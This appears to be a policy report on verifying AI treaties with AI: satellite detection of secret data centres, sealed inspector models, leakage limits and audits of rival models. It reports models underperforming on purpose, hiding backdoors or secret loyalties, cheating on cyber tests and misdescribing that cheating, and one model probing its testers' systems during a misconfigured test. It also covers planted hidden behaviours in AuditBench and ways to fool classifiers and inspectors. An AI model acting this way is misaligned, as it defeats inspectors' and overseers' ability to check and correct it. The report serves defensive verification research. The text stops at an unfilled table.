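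The AI combines signals that would mean little separately. *Google Omaha*, a site profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents using satellite images, a model of cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and data on chip availability and efficiency. A secret site would have no filings, so the AI would have to rely on shipping records, unexplained electricity use or a cluster of job advertisements.

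Finally, the AI ranks the candidates. Human analysts study those at the top, point better satellites at them, and decide whether to ask the other government for an explanation or a visit. Morić and Korda think a government's refusal to explain is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find on site.

### What gives a data centre away

Seen from above, a very large AI data centre usually has a pale flat roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and a lot of cooling equipment. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Cooling is the most telling feature, but it becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks. *How to Catch a GPU* works through three sizes:

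| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers, or large chiller plants | Cooling towers are mostly on buildings at least nine times as big |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Similar units serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

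A data centre draws a high, steady electrical load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. A 100 kW load does not stand out among those of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Satellite images show little about what is inside a data centre. The Federation's report cites two sceptics, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that it is hard to determine the number, type or power use of chips from these images. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that true cooling capacity can be twice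 or half the estimate, depending on fan speed.

Overhead images can still settle a narrow question. xAI's Colossus data centre had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The observers knew where to look, what to count and what the limit was.

### How well AI does it

The most direct test used an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The paper uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size below which detection becomes much harder, but warns that this figure rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

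The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. In its report, it calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present" and doubts that analysts could find even very large ones without already knowing where they are, because the buildings can look generic. The two positions are compatible, since recognising a data centre in a picture of one is much easier than finding one in a whole country, where the AI also has to reject every warehouse and hospital.

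AI is further along at spotting construction in general. *Smartflow* (2025) describes a deep-learning model that searches wide areas for heavy construction, using images from several satellite systems taken at the beginning, middle and end of a period. The model flags industrial and commercial projects, ignores houses, roads and sports fields, and can detect land clearing before building starts. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to interpret such detections. It draws on a dataset of heavy construction from a US intelligence research programme and free European satellite images, in which each pixel covers ten metres on the ground. Either system would help to find new data centres, but would also pick up new factories.

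General-purpose models have a weaker record with overhead images. Innodata's *AI Aircraft Detection from Space* tested nine of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, on identifying and counting objects in 300 satellite images from a public aircraft dataset. Innodata concluded that the results exposed something fundamental about the state of AI vision. The company sells AI training data, so it has an interest in finding gaps in what models can do. All nine models are also now well behind the best available.

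The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. It also compares series of radar images to detect undeclared activity at nuclear sites between observations. There is little evidence on its use of machine learning. In an internal poll from 2020, 86 percent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI and machine learning would help the agency's surveillance work, but the poll did not measure detection rates.

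### Inspections without inspectors

Morić and Korda make the most detailed proposal for replacing on-site inspections of nuclear weapons with satellites. They published it in November 2025, three months before the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Because Russia opposed intrusive inspections, they suggested what they call cooperative technical means, in which each side helps the other's satellites. For example, a country would open chosen silo doors as a satellite passed over, or paint identifying codes on its bombers.

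The plan uses AI for two tasks. One algorithm would find, classify and count bombers in radar images, then direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes when the sky clears. Morić and Korda illustrate this with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. A second algorithm would monitor the roads around warhead stores for disturbed ground. The inspected side could make this easier by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, since a passing truck would disturb either.

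Morić and Korda have some evidence that remote monitoring is enough to catch large violations. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government still had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But Morić and Korda concede that satellites cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy, would probably miss the movement of a few weapons, and would at first detect less cheating than a system with on-site inspections.

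*Arms control and EDT* considers it unlikely that new technologies will compensate for a lack of trust between rivals, and reports that most commentators want AI to assist human officials, not replace them. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear history that good verification of AI agreements means avoiding worst-case thinking. A government that assumes there is a hidden laboratory under every building the AI has not flagged would never accept satellite monitoring as sufficient.

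The plan would also work much less well for AI. Bombers come in a few known types and sit at known bases, and under this plan their owners would help with the satellite count. Inspectors searching for a hidden data centre would have none of these advantages, so their main problem would be false alarms.

### Five real sites among 10,000

Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that might be secret data centres, and five of them are. An AI that flags 90 percent of the real ones finds 4.5 of them on average. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 9,995 buildings, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in 23 is correct. New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and at that pace inspectors would need almost six years to visit every flagged building.

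With a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the same AI produces about one false flag. More than four in five of its flags are then correct, and inspectors could visit every flagged site within a few months. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so inspectors learn little about an AI's usefulness from an announcement that it finds 90 percent of hidden sites.

Such a low false alarm rate is hard to demonstrate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.01 percent, testers would have to run the AI on about 30,000 innocent buildings without a single false flag. To be equally confident that it detects at least 90 percent of hidden sites, they would have to test it on 29 such sites without a miss, and no public collection of covert AI data centres exists.

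A second source of evidence helps. Suppose suspicious purchase records turn up for half of the real sites and 5 percent of the innocent ones. Of the roughly 104 buildings flagged under the 1 percent rate, about two real sites and five innocent ones would have both signals, so nearly a third of the buildings with both would be real. But discarding the rest would lose half of the real sites that the images had caught, so it makes more sense to rank the suspects than to discard any.

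The calculation also assumes that the two errors are unrelated. A bitcoin mine would look suspicious in photographs, heat images and electricity records, all for the same reason. An AI that treated these as three independent clues would be much too confident. Estimates of how much each source adds are still largely guesswork. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including ways to find covert projects, and ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

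### Hiding from the AI

The shortage of examples affects training as well as testing. Developers can train an AI on the many ordinary data centres, but a government building a secret one will try to avoid the features they share. Starting from a general model can partly make up for the shortage. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), which compares building work in India with its planning status, trains simple classifiers on image features from a general-purpose network. This method needs fewer examples, but it still needs a few good ones.

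Wasil and colleagues note that a government could also hide a data centre by putting it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or building it inside a power station. Supplying the power is easier than it seems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The computing that chips deliver per watt is also growing about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, the same computing power would need about 10 MW after five and a half years, roughly the level at which Clymer's classifier began to fail.

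A country that put decoy cooling towers on a hundred empty sheds would double the number of false flags in the example above. Jingjie He, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), discusses how someone might deceive the AI itself, and cites research on attacking a model without access to its internal workings. In such an attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, finds small changes to an image that fool it, and relies on the same changes fooling the original. A state could try this on its own rooftops, but it could not check whether the changes had fooled its rival's classified system, which gives the searcher an advantage.

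Splitting a secret AI project into small pieces is probably the best way to hide it from satellites. A shipping container holding a hundred H100-equivalents looks like any other air-conditioned container. If an AI flags containers with chips no more often than those without, its flags provide no information, however many containers there are.

A project that spreads its training across many sites still has to buy chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under one proposed treaty's limits, and that a larger run of 10^26 operations would cost several billion. Banks already look for criminals who split large payments into small ones, and an AI could search for chip purchases split the same way. According to the paper, no single tool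 of this kind would defeat a determined state.

AI would also help governments hide treaty violations. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also flood the world with disinformation and noise, which would make human spies more important. The tools that police use to predict crime could help counterintelligence officers predict where those spies will operate. A government could also run its own image classifier on the design of a secret site and revise the design until the classifier no longer flagged it.

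It is hard to say whether AI helps the searcher or the hider more. The searcher has one lasting advantage, because satellite images stay in archives. If AI misses a building in 2028, a more advanced system could still identify it in 2032 from old images of its foundations, which can show how many rows of computers a hall will hold. This helps only if there is still time to respond four years later.

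### How many chips would stay hidden

AI 2040's estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips depends mainly on how concentrated the chips are. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the scenario's case, say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, the customer records that would lead governments to the rest belong to companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips.

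In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The team thinks China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of them, or between 200,000 and 2.8 million. One branch of the story assumes 500,000, a third of the team's median estimate.

The team's 80 percent interval leaves a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it, and the estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The team says that substantial uncertainty remains, that many of its members had different intuitions while writing, and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

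Public records fall well short of 98.5 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15 percent. The paper estimates that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could have roughly a million chips at most. Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they can inspect sites and compel companies to hand over records.

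Smuggling estimates provide another check on AI 2040's range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total. If all the smuggled chips stayed hidden until 2029, they would make up between 0.15 and 0.8 percent of the scenario's world total, which is within that range. Smuggling after 2025 would raise the share, while wear and obsolescence would lower it.

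Customer records are also worst at tracing smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. Assuming a price of $30,000 a chip, the shipments contained fewer than 500 chips, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000.

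## AI inspectors inside a rival's data centres

Even if the inspecting state knows where a data centre is, somebody has to examine code, computing logs or research records to find out what the chips there are doing. These are among the things that governments and companies most want to hide. An AI inspector runs on computers inside the inspected state's facility, reads the material there, and sends out only a verdict in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". The operators then erase the AI and its copies of the material.

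Some checks on a data centre don't need an AI that reads secrets, such as those that use readings from the chips to monitor their activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that distinguishes training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It uses routine readings of a chip's physical behaviour, which contain nothing about a model's weights or training data. They tested 20 types of disguise on nine models of chip. But such readings show only that a chip is training something, not what the training is for.

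A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of a claim. For example, the proof could show that a model produced a particular output without revealing the model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could cover the training of the most advanced models, where regulators now rely on developers' own reports. The claim has to be mathematically exact, like "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations" and unlike "this is not dangerous research".

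Human inspectors can judge vague claims, and states are used to sending their own inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 31 arms-control agreements, and in the bilateral ones the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. *Article IX* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research, and these auditors would learn a great deal about the organisations.

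### One design, step by step

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes how two hostile governments could check each other's data centres without trusting each other's chips. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The draft assumes a treaty that allows states to run only approved AI models and bans using them for purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. The verification equipment would attach to existing data centres, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware.

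The design works as follows for a single question to a chatbot.

1. The question and the answer cross the cable that connects a group of AI chips to the outside world. A network tap, a simple device on that cable, sees both, along with everything else that passes. Guards and sensors check that the chips have no other way to communicate.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state. The inspected state receives a copy of them and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
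3. The inspected state keeps the full records. It also writes a manifest, which declares what each stretch of traffic was, for instance a chatbot's reply or a file download.
4. At any later time, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random and demands the records behind them.
5. The inspected state passes those records to a sealed evaluation environment in the same data centre. This consists of at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. It has no connection to the outside except a few one-way links that both sides watch.
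6. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, then runs the declared model again on the declared question. The new answer should match the recorded one. The chips that do the heavy arithmetic never receive the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot simply copy it.
7. Each cluster judges whether the work complied with the treaty.
8. The clusters compare verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. If all is well, the message need contain only the hashes that the inspecting state asked about. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

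The inspected state fails outright if it can't produce a record that matches its hash. If the recomputed answer differs, or the clusters give different results, the cause might be a false declaration or a technical fault, so both sides investigate.

The inspecting state commits to nothing in advance, whereas the inspected state has to commit to everything. It can't know which records it will have to produce, and the hashes prevent it from rewriting them. This makes a small sample powerful. If a share p of the workloads breaks the treaty and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

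1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a state that breaks the rules in one workload out of a thousand. They would need the same number of checks whether the data centre ran a million workloads or a billion.

### The step that needs an AI

Most of this design requires no judgement, since it consists of copying traffic, computing hashes, picking samples and comparing outputs. Step 6 runs an AI model only to check whether it produces the same output again. Even part of step 7 is mechanical, because a program can look up whether a model is on the approved list.

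An AI inspector becomes useful when the rule is vague. Suppose the treaty bans dangerous research, and the records show an engineer asking a model to make a training method more efficient. The engineer might be building a more powerful system or trying to make safety experiments cheaper, and the code could look almost the same in either case. An inspector has to read the surrounding work to judge which. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day, far too many for human auditors, and the inspected state would not want people to read even a few.

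According to Cankaya, Hausenloy and Li have built an inspector of roughly this type around Anthropic's model Claude. It reads a record of a chip's activity and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind the verdict. But in their demonstration, it used readings such as power and temperature to tell whether a chip was training a model and how big the model was. A conventional classifier can do much of this. Anthropic's Clio comes closer to judging meaning, since it sorts the company's customer conversations by topic. Anthropic deliberately doesn't let Clio's findings trigger automatic enforcement.

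The inspected state keeps its records, so a better AI can reread them later. A government that writes its records to get past this year's inspector therefore also risks being caught by a better one in three years. As with archived satellite images, though, the discovery may come too late.

### A model as a confidential go-between

The sealed room in step 5 has a precedent in cryptography. Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. They could each tell a trusted friend, but cryptographic protocols can give them the answer without one. These protocols work well for small, precise questions, but nobody can write down the exact calculation needed to decide whether a pile of documents describes a weapons project.

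*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and what may go in and come out. In one example that resembles treaty inspection, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, but the company doesn't want to show its code. The model reads the code and can answer only yes or no.

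Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for this to work. The model must keep no memory of what it has read, the parties must be able to verify and control everything that flows in and out, and the model must be both honest and good enough at the task. To show what full assurance might involve, they imagine a model built into a chip that the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip sits in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and switching off the power wipes its memory.

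The guarantee is still weaker than a cryptographic one, because confidence in a model rests on tests of how it has behaved so far rather than on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. But the model can answer questions that no cryptographic protocol can handle. It is also much faster than running a language model under cryptographic protection, which takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word), according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

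The two approaches might be combined. The inspected state could run an agreed inspector model on its own files and publish a zero-knowledge proof that the model answered "compliant". Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving that such a model had processed a million tokens of code, in separate pieces, would take one chip about four and a half days, which any government could afford. But a model this small would judge compliance poorly, and it would miss anything that depends on files in different pieces. The inspected state could also use its own copy of the inspector to practise getting past it.

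In their only experiment, Shumailov and colleagues gave a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether each had been correctly coloured with three colours, so that no two connected points matched. The model was right 35 percent of the time and recognised only 14 percent of the correct colourings. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. A more lasting finding is that the model did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring. Ordinary software should therefore handle exact questions, leaving the AI those that software can't answer.

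### What the prototypes have done

Antony Rowstron of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has built the closest thing to a working AI inspector of secret code. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the system. One AI, working for the inspecting side, breaks a broad question into many narrow ones and puts them to a second AI, the auditor, which can search and read the private files. A filter blocks every reply from the auditor except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", so the inspecting side never learns the reasons behind the answers.

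Rowstron tested the inspecting AI on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The first two questions were whether the code did what the paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. Of the 42 answers, 37 were yes. Rowstron checked the other five and thought they were right. When Rowstron gave the AI the wrong paper for each set of code, all 42 answers were no. The original audits took 20 to 85 minutes each.

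The answers were less stable for the vaguer questions: whether the code was complete, whether it was of professional quality, and whether it implemented its cryptography correctly. None of these concerned the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when the paper changed. Rowstron reads the changed answers as borderline cases and suggests asking for probabilities instead of one-word answers.

In one case the auditor wrongly judged a project called StreamBox complete and of good prototype quality. An AI coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty shells in a tidy set of folders. The auditor had correctly found that StreamBox did not do what its paper described, but it treated each question separately and did not use that finding when judging completeness and quality. In all, the coding tool's findings contradicted 11 of the auditor's 105 answers. Both ran on the same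 Google model, so they probably miss some of the same problems, and the real number of errors may be higher.

The prototype also didn't keep the code secret from everyone. Rowstron simulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's model over the internet, which no government would allow for its military research. A smaller model could run entirely on site, but its judgement would be somewhat worse.

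Duddu and He ran models with 7 to 9 billion weights inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that other software can't read and that can certify which program it is running. On three tasks, such as answering questions about a private document, their system answered almost as well as the unprotected models and leaked a negligible amount of sensitive information. The system depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, which rival governments are unlikely to do. Nvidia's version of this protection does not fully protect against well-resourced attackers, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). For this reason, Cankaya's design relies on three sets of computers that check one another.

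### How much a verdict gives away

An AI inspector that gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts a day can reveal at most one bit per verdict, which adds up to 125 bytes a day or about 46 kilobytes a year. The weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so smuggling them out through the inspector's verdicts would take nearly 18 million years.

An honest inspector would reveal even less. If 999 of every 1,000 verdicts are "compliant", each one is so predictable that a day's verdicts together carry only about 11 bits of information.

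But some secrets are small enough to leak through the answers. Rowstron points out that a questioner who can ask anything can extract a secret one bit at a time, by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on. A 256-bit encryption key would take 256 questions, or about six hours at 1,000 verdicts a day. Rowstron therefore limits each session to about 40 questions. With four possible answers, each reply can carry two bits, so a session leaks at most 80. This limit is tight for real work, since one of Rowstron's own audits took 54 questions. It would also still allow the key to be extracted in four sessions, so the inspected state would need to limit the number of sessions and approve the questions, which Rowstron says would be easy to add.

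Approving the questions an AI inspector may answer matters more than counting the bits in its answers. A one-bit answer to "Does this laboratory have a model that can break into our navy's networks?" might be worth more to a rival than a gigabyte of source code. A reassuring answer can be sensitive too, because a rival that learns for certain that a country has no secret project knows it need not fear one.

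A dishonest inspector could hide information in its behaviour. Cankaya notes that if the inspecting state's computers deliberately produce a wrong result, the clusters disagree and nothing comes out, and this failure conveys one bit. The timing of a verdict could convey more. The design therefore limits how many faults either side will tolerate, and the inspected state's equipment receives every outgoing message and forwards it at a time the inspector does not control. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter, a much stricter standard than Rowstron's 80 bits. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop about such systems, Cankaya calls moving confidential information into the sealed facility a key challenge.

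Written reports can leak far more than verdicts. A 500-word report is about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits as a computer normally stores them, which equals 24 days of verdicts. Duddu and He found that a model inside an enclave still gave away sensitive details in its answers, so they trained it to resist trick questions and added a second model to spot leaks and a third to rewrite the offending text. In their tests, a program listed the sensitive items by picking out names and similar details. Such a list would do little to protect a laboratory whose main secret is an idea, because the inspector might paraphrase the idea without using any word on the list.

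### Selected and misleading records

A cheating government will try to control what the inspector reads. Cankaya's design makes this difficult for traffic that crosses a tap, because the inspected state must produce exactly what it sent and the model must give the same answer when rerun. Research plans, meeting notes and code on an engineer's laptop never cross the tap. Rowstron's system hashes the files at the start so that nobody can alter them during the audit, but this can't show that the owner handed over every file.

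A government could show an AI inspector a harmless program and run a different one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes audits that could partly remedy this. An AI reads private code inside an enclave and attaches its score to the code's hash. Inspectors can then check that the program running on the chips has the same hash.

Records can also contain text written to mislead the AI that reads them. Rowstron accepts that this is unavoidable, because an inspector has to read suspicious files to do its job. As a deterrent, the system keeps a signed log of everything the auditor read, so an attempt at deception leaves permanent evidence. But only the inspected side can decrypt the detailed log, and no court can force a great power to hand over its key, as one might force a company to.

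Making an inspector trustworthy also conflicts with making it hard to fool. Both governments will want to examine the inspector model thoroughly before they rely on it, but Shumailov and colleagues observe that anyone who has a copy of a model can search privately for inputs that fool it, which makes openly available models risky. A cheating state can practise for as long as it likes, and the inspecting state then sees only a record that looks innocent. The best defence is probably to recheck old records with a model built after they were written, because nobody could have practised on it.

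### Disputed verdicts

Small samples can be powerful when every check is perfect, but they lose most of that advantage when the check is a judgement that can be wrong. With 10,000 perfect checks a day, inspectors are almost certain to catch a state that breaks the treaty in one workload out of a thousand. If an AI judges the same 10,000 workloads and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, varying by about ten from day to day. The ten or so real violations in the sample would be hard to notice against that variation. Over a month, they would add about 300 flags to about 3,000 false alarms. That increase would stand out if the false alarm rate were constant and known exactly, but the rate would change whenever the laboratory started a new kind of work.

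Commenters raised this problem under the web version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. One argued that a cheating state could wait until false alarms had led the inspecting state to ignore anomalies, then hide its violations among them without having to evade the samples. Cankaya acknowledges that deterrence weakens if a government can pass off violations as malfunctions, and that a treaty would collapse if every bug counted as a violation. The draft proposes testing to learn the typical false alarms in advance, then an agreed series of steps that disclose more and more until the cause is clear, but it doesn't specify the steps. Each step would reveal some of an innocent state's secrets, and with 100 false alarms a day, even a generous government would soon object.

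If each side brought its own AI inspector, the two would often disagree about vague rules, as the unstable answers in Rowstron's tests suggest, and under Cankaya's design any disagreement blocks the verdict. The sides could avoid this by agreeing on one model and each running an identical copy on its own computers. The copies would have to give the same verdict on the same records, so a mismatch would point to faulty or sabotaged hardware. But nothing would check the model's judgement, and every copy would share any flaw or backdoor.

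AI judgement seems most useful as a filter. The treaty would use exact rules where possible, such as a list of approved models, and the AI would pick out the few records that deserve a closer look under the agreed procedure. A verdict of "probably forbidden research" would then start an inquiry, not serve as an accusation.

### Work done somewhere else

An inspector sees only what happens on the monitored chips. A commenter on the same web page thought exact recomputation would make those chips so slow and awkward that serious work, forbidden or not, would move elsewhere. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and inspectors can't easily recheck a sample. Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem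 and suggests starting with models in use, while relying on audits of finished models until inspectors can verify training.

The design could probably show that a data centre declared to be running chatbots isn't secretly training a model, since training would use computing power that the declared work doesn't explain. But it can't yet confirm that a declared training run followed the rules, which is a serious gap because many proposed treaties are mainly about training.

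Training across several sites is even harder to inspect, because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and inspectors have to make sure that none of it goes to chips they don't know about. Another commenter suggested monitoring every site and requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match the hashes of data reaching the next. Cankaya would instead sample the links at random, and expects the largest data centres to become big enough to train a model on one site.

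A monitored site can also send data around the tap, for example through faint radio signals or fluctuations on its power line. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. One kilobit per second is about 11 megabytes a day, so copying out the weights of Llama 3.1-405B would take around 200 years. But 11 megabytes is nearly two million words, enough to secretly send an approved model many questions and collect the answers. To limit such queries, the inspecting state could compare the chips' capacity with the work declared in the manifest, or order the chips to fill their memory with random data and then test whether it is all there.

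None of these measures helps with a data centre that the inspecting state doesn't know about. One commenter noted that the proposal needs chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed, and called undeclared sites an important problem that is outside the scope of the design and depends more on politics than on technology.

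## Examining a rival's model

A treaty may also limit a model's capabilities or goals, in which case inspectors have to examine the model itself. Even if hashes have already shown that this model is the one running on the rival's chips, it is still a file of billions of numbers that no person wrote, and nobody can predict its behaviour by reading them. An AI inspector questions the model, studies its internal activity while it runs, or both.

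### Three claims, in order of difficulty

The easiest claim to check is that the model lacks a banned capability, such as skill at cyberattacks above an agreed level. Baker and colleagues treat this as a basic verification task. The treaty names a test, and inspectors confirm that the declared model got the score its owner reports. A low score does not prove low danger. Breaking into a test network proves that a model has the skill, but a model that fails may only need better tools, more time or a different prompt.

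It is harder to show that a model has no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Inspectors testing for a capability can work through the tasks that worry them, but a trigger could be in any possible input. The hidden behaviour might be a secret loyalty. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes executives who fantasise about AIs that appear to obey everybody while working for a small group. A backdoor can also defeat the capability check, because an owner could train a model to fail every hacking test unless the prompt contains a password.

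The hardest claim to verify is that the model's goals are safe. Verifying it requires knowing what the model would do in situations that nobody can fully stage, such as a real chance to seize control of a data centre. The model's owner may not know this either.

### An owner who wants to pass

Unlike a laboratory auditing its own model, foreign inspectors get only the access the treaty grants, and the model's owner may want them to find nothing. A treaty has to describe its inspection methods in some detail, so the inspected state can first run the same tests itself and retrain the model until it passes.

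According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. That gives a laboratory some comfort but doesn't help a state inspecting a rival's model, because a cheating owner would tell the model to underperform.

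The owner's interests are closer to the inspector's on the question of the model's goals, since no government wants an AI that is plotting against it. But a government may prefer not to find out. In AI 2027, DeepCent suspects that its best model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government, out of wishful thinking, orders DeepCent to adopt an alignment strategy that won't reduce performance much. If foreign inspectors had then found a problem, the government would have needed to know about it but had strong reasons not to believe them.

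### How the methods work

In a behavioural test, inspectors write tasks, run the model on them many times and score the results. With access to the weights, they can also train the model briefly on the banned task, which may bring out a skill that it hides in ordinary tests. Testing a capable model can be risky. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems.

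Asking the model what it has done is easy but unreliable. The Decoder reports that in AISI's experiments, models that had cheated on cyber tests described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often said it was permitted.

Other methods belong to interpretability, the effort to work out what a model computes by examining its internals. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for two kinds of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. They can then run the probe while the model processes new text. Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour it should detect, and an inspector has no examples of behaviour that the rival has kept secret.

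A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each list of the model's activations from a few components, called features, out of a large dictionary. Researchers, or another AI, look at which texts activate a feature and give it a label, such as "criticism of government". An inspector can then see which features are active when the model answers a question. The output is long and noisy, so someone still has to guess which features matter.

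A lie detector for models is usually a classifier trained on statements known to be true or false, or on honest and deceptive answers. It may use the model's activations or only its text. In AI 2027, OpenBrain had such detectors before the crisis over Agent-4, but the AI companies had been ignoring them because they raised so many false alarms. The detector that worked was trained on lies Agent-4 had told. A foreign inspector would rarely have examples of the rival model's lies to train on.

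An auditing agent is an AI that uses these tools itself. It talks to the model, reads what the tools return, forms a guess about what is wrong and tests it with more questions. This is the closest existing equivalent to an AI inspector for models.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how good an auditor is by giving it a model whose secret they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it. It also reports that in a later exercise, which tested ten detection methods, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. AISI published the results of that later exercise in December 2025. Human teams are scarce and can't repeat an exercise once they know the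 answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor instead.

Researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In one, the model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned a behaviour from 3,000 example conversations that showed it, mixed with ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had shown it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed a model good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised its earlier confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

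The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write 25,000 tokens per audit before making ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
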